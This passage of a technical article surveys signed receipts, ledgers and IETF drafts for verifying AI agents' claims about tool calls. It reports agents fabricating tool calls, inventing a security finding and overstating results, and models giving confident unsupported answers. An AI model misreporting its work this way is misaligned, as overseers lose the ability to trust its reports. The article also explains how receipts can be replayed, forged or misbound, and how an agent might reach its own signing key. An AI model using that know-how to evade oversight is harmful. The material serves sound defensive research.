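Suppose Ann asks her agent on Tuesday how many unpaid invoices she has. The agent searches and finds three, and the runtime creates receipt 51. On Monday, in a different session, the same search had found eight, and the runtime had created receipt 20. The table shows what happens to three possible answers:

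| Check | "Three", citing receipt 51 | "Five", citing receipt 51 | "Eight", citing receipt 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the signature valid? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the number match the receipt? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is the receipt in Tuesday's ledger? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | Accept | Reject | Reject |

Only the ledger check can catch Monday's receipt 20 if it is reused on Tuesday, because the signed data does not identify the session. If a fault copied the receipt into Tuesday's ledger, or the software restored Monday's ledger by mistake, all the checks would pass. Adding a session ID to the signed data would fix this, provided the verifier compared it with the current session's ID.

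A verifier could also use the signed time to reject any receipt from before the session began, though Basu does not describe such a rule for receipts. As designed, the verifier would report Monday's search as a fabricated call because it cannot find the receipt. The claim should be rejected, but the reason given would be wrong, which could mislead whoever investigates.

The printed signature formula also leaves out the number of results, although Basu states that changing it would invalidate the signature. Someone who could edit the stored receipt could therefore change the count from three to five without affecting the signature. The formula does cover the hash of the full output, so a verifier that has kept the output can confirm that it is unaltered and recount the invoices.

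A receipt can also go out of date within its own session. If Ann pays an invoice after the search, receipt 51 still supports the claim of "three". The same applies to the test run that Mythos 5 cited. A receipt for that run would cover the test command's parameters but not necessarily the files the command reads, so it would remain valid after the code changed. The ledger might reveal the problem by listing a later edit, but the verifier would need a rule that an edit voids earlier tests. Alternatively, the runtime could add a hash of the tested code to the receipt, much as Tiwari and colleagues did for claims about software.

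Receipts would have helped most with the invented security finding, because the agent would have had no receipt to cite. They would have helped less with the "healthy" release. The search for one type of error had presumably found none, so a receipt showing zero results would have appeared to support the much broader claim that there were no errors.

### How many false claims the receipts exposed

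Basu tested the design on 1,800 simulated agent responses in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were accurate and 1,200 contained a deliberate error, with 200 of each type:

| Error | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Citing a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Claiming to have found nothing when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| Changing a fact, such as a name or price | 89.1% |
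| Changing the number of results | 87.6% |
| Presenting an inference as a direct observation | 82.3% |
| Citing a web page the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The verifier raised a false alarm on 4% of the accurate responses and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. The best alternative, a classifier trained to recognize suspicious responses, detected 68% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the accurate responses. Asking the model the same question twice and comparing the answers detected 45% of the errors.

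Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types are equally common and their rates average 87%. Each type has 200 cases, so every rate from a single run would be a multiple of 0.5%. None of the six rates is a multiple of 0.5%, so they might be averages over several runs. It is also unclear why the verifier missed 6% of the invented calls, since it only had to check whether each call's ID existed.

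More importantly, Basu did not test genuine receipts from another session. The results therefore cover only fabrication and misreporting. The ledger's design makes it reasonable to expect protection against replay, but the tests did not confirm it.

### Binding a claim to its evidence and its run

An agent's report may contain dozens of claims. Even if every citation and every log entry is genuine, someone can attach a citation to the wrong claim or combine the citations from one run with the log of another. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, published in October, address this by computing one hash over everything that belongs together. In simplified form:

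J = H(log ‖ claim ‖ position ‖ evidence ‖ versions)

The log is the ordered record of the run up to and including the answer. The position identifies which characters in the answer make up the claim. The evidence is the cited passages, with their hashes and locations. The versions identify the documents and permissions in force during the run.

To check a receipt, the verifier finds the claim at the recorded position, rereads the cited passage and recomputes J. If someone has moved the receipt to another claim or another run, at least one input will differ.

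Hu and colleagues tested this with 1,280 substitutions, such as moving a claim or swapping parts of two runs. Their verifier detected 1,275 of them (99.6%) and wrongly rejected 0.3% of valid receipts. They also compared it with simpler designs on claims that someone had moved:

| What the receipt contains | Moved claims detected |
|---|---|
| A citation and a separate log | 18% |
| A citation and a log with the same run ID | 23% |
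| One hash over the claim, evidence and log | 99% |

The small benefit of a shared run ID suggests a limit to using signed session IDs in Basu's design. A signed session ID would reveal that a receipt presented on Tuesday came from Monday's session, but it would not show which sentence in Tuesday's answer a receipt supports. Basu's verifier would still detect a mismatch in numbers or key facts, but it might miss a receipt matched to the wrong claim if two claims in the same report both contained the number three.

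Removing any one of the main checks reduced detection of the substitution that check was meant to catch to between 2% and 6%, while the other checks kept working. Creating and checking a receipt took about two milliseconds, so the added time is unlikely to be a reason for leaving a check out.

In a separate test with changing documents, the system rejected 99.5% of out-of-date sources. But J cannot show that the whole package is from today, because every hash still matches if someone presents yesterday's log, answer and receipts together as today's. The verifier needs independent information about which run it should be checking.

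### When a reader guesses the missing link

Many agents cite their sources with short IDs that mean something only within one run. If the saved log omits the table that explains these IDs, a reader may guess what they mean. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often two language models did this.

The saved runs came from the simulated bank in AgentDojo, the benchmark on which MemoryDojo is based. In one run, the agent reads a bill, transfers money to the account named in it, and gives "in-3" as the basis for the transfer. A reader can see from the log that the account number came from the bill, but needs a separate table to learn that "in-3" refers to the bill and not to something else, such as the user's request.

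GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each read 64 such cases with and without the table. In 28 of them, a reader needed the table to tell what the agent had cited, so the right response without it was to decline to answer.

| Reader | Table included | Supported answer | Correctly declined | Unsupported answer | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
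| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Even without the table, Sonnet found every earlier log record that contained the value in question, in all 64 cases. Its mistake was to treat the most likely source as the one the agent had cited.

Of Sonnet's 26 unsupported answers, 22 were correct according to the full record. A test of accuracy alone would have counted those 22 as successes, but an overseer with the same incomplete log could not have told them apart from the four wrong ones. Luna guessed less well, with 12 of 21 correct. Asking a second model would not have been a reliable check, because the two models gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 of the 64 cases.

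The researchers also wrote a simple program that matched the text and looked up the IDs. It gave the right response in all 64 cases, declining to answer whenever the table was necessary but missing. Each model still made 15 errors when given the table. An overseer should use the program for questions this mechanical.

The researchers removed the tables themselves, so the results do not show how often real logs lack them. The study also drew its cases from only 13 banking tasks, had each model answer each version only once, and included no human investigators. Both models now have successors, which may be more likely to report that a link is missing.

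### Two proposals submitted to the IETF

In August 2026, two developers submitted drafts on signed evidence for AI agents to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Both are individual proposals, not standards. Such drafts expire within six months unless updated.

Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, proposes a digitally signed receipt for each decision to allow or refuse a tool call. Basu's receipts, by contrast, need the same secret key for signing and checking, so an outside auditor who could verify them could also forge them.

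Farley's receipts have an optional session ID, which the signature covers when present, but no nonce or sequence number. If someone presents a receipt as proof of current permission, the draft recommends rejecting it if it is more than 24 hours old. A receipt from 3 p.m. on Monday would therefore still pass at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, unless it named Monday's session and the verifier checked the ID. Farley sets no age limit for audits, which makes sense because auditors need to examine old decisions.

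A receipt that allows an action does not show that the action took place. Farley requires a separate receipt for that, which the software issues after the tool has run.

The format can also include statements from other parties, such as a fund administrator's signed confirmation that the agent may use certain data. The administrator's signature covers the statement and its date, but not the decision the statement accompanies. The same statement can therefore appear in many receipts, and the recipient has to judge whether it is relevant to each one. Farley acknowledges this, but it still makes misbinding possible.

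Schrock (2026), in *An Authorization Evidence Challenge for High-Risk Agent Actions*, starts from the other end, with a service that needs more evidence before it will act. Suppose an agent asks a bank to pay a supplier $5,000:

1. The bank refuses and returns a challenge. This contains a nonce, an expiry time, a hash of the exact payment and a list of missing evidence, such as a manager's approval no more than 300 seconds old.
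2. The agent obtains the approval and returns it with the challenge.
3. The bank recomputes the hash from the payment the agent is now requesting. If the amount or the supplier has changed, the bank refuses.
4. The bank marks the nonce as used, and only then examines the approval.
5. If the approval meets the bank's current rules, the bank can go on to decide about the payment.

An inadequate approval still uses up the nonce, so the agent needs a new challenge to try again. The age limit is necessary because, as in remote attestation, a new nonce can accompany old evidence.

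Schrock states that the challenge does not give permission or ensure that the payment happens only once. An agent that returned to a checkpoint could request a new challenge for a payment it had already made, so the bank would still need an idempotency key.

### A dishonest or mistaken signer

A signature shows which key signed a receipt, but the key's owner may be wrong or lying. Basu acknowledges that anyone who steals the key can forge receipts, and Hu and colleagues assume that the software recording the run is honest. Their hash uses no secret key, so anyone able to replace both the log and the receipts could forge a matching set.

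Coding agents can often run commands on the machine that hosts their own runtime. If the signing key is on that machine too, whether the agent can read it depends on how well the operating system isolates the key from the agent. Keeping the key on another machine is safer. Remote attestation can add evidence that the approved runtime is running.

Another answer is to require a signature from somebody with no stake in the agent's claim. Farley counts a supporting statement as independent only if a different party signed it and the verifier obtained that party's key separately. For example, a bank could sign its own confirmation of a transfer, which a dishonest runtime could still withhold but could not forge.

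A runtime that is working as intended can still sign a misleading receipt. In the example of the MCP flaw, Bob's agent received the answer to Ann's question about a different invoice. A receipt made by Bob's runtime would have paired his question with her answer. If the invoice server had made the receipt when the tool ran, it would have included the hash of Ann's question, and Bob's software could have detected that this did not match the hash of his. The software closest to the tool is therefore best placed to make the receipt, for the same reason that call-ID binding works only if the ID comes from the original call.

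Missing receipts are harder to detect than altered ones. In Farley's design, a receipt can contain the hash of the one before it, so removing one from the middle breaks the chain. But if an operator deletes the last of five receipts, which may well be the most damaging, the remaining four still form a valid chain. Farley proposes that the issuer regularly sign the number of receipts and the final hash, and store them where the issuer cannot later change them.

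### A genuine receipt for an unsupported claim

A receipt can pass every check and still not support the claim it is attached to. Suppose an agent writes that order 2941 has shipped and cites a page that reads "order 2941 has not shipped". Hu and colleagues' basic test for support accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the cited passage. This claim would pass because all of its words are in the passage.

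The researchers knew this test was weak and kept its result separate from the check for tampering. In an early trial, their verifier rejected all 144 receipts with structural faults but accepted all 16 false claims that reused the words of their sources.

The word-matching test accepted 32% of the unsupported claims in a set of 384 claims that human reviewers had judged. A stricter test, which also compares numbers, names and dates and checks for contradictions, accepted 7%. On kinds of error it was not designed to catch, the stricter test accepted 9%, while a language model acting as judge accepted 12.5%.

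These tests make receipts much more useful, but an overseer should still see separate results for whether the receipt is intact and whether it supports the claim. A single label such as "verified" could hide the fact that an intact receipt doesn't support the claim. In Basu's trial, 1.3% of the claims rated "Fully Verified" were false, mainly because the tool had returned wrong information.

### Remembering what has been used

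An agent can harmlessly cite the same search result in several answers, but a service that accepts single-use approvals needs a stored record of their use, as the cases of rewound agents showed. Schrock's draft shows how much work keeping that record takes.

All the bank's servers must share one record of used nonces, or divide it so that exactly one server is responsible for each nonce. If a server cannot reach the record, it must refuse the request and report that the record is unavailable. It must not report that the agent reused a nonce, because it could not check whether the nonce had been used.

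Expiry times keep the record from growing forever. If a bank issues 1,000 challenges a minute and each expires after 15 minutes, it must store about 15,000 at a time, plus any it is still processing. When the record is full, the bank must refuse new requests instead of deleting entries that are still live. Schrock also recommends per-user limits, because one busy or hostile customer could otherwise fill the record and block everyone else's payments.
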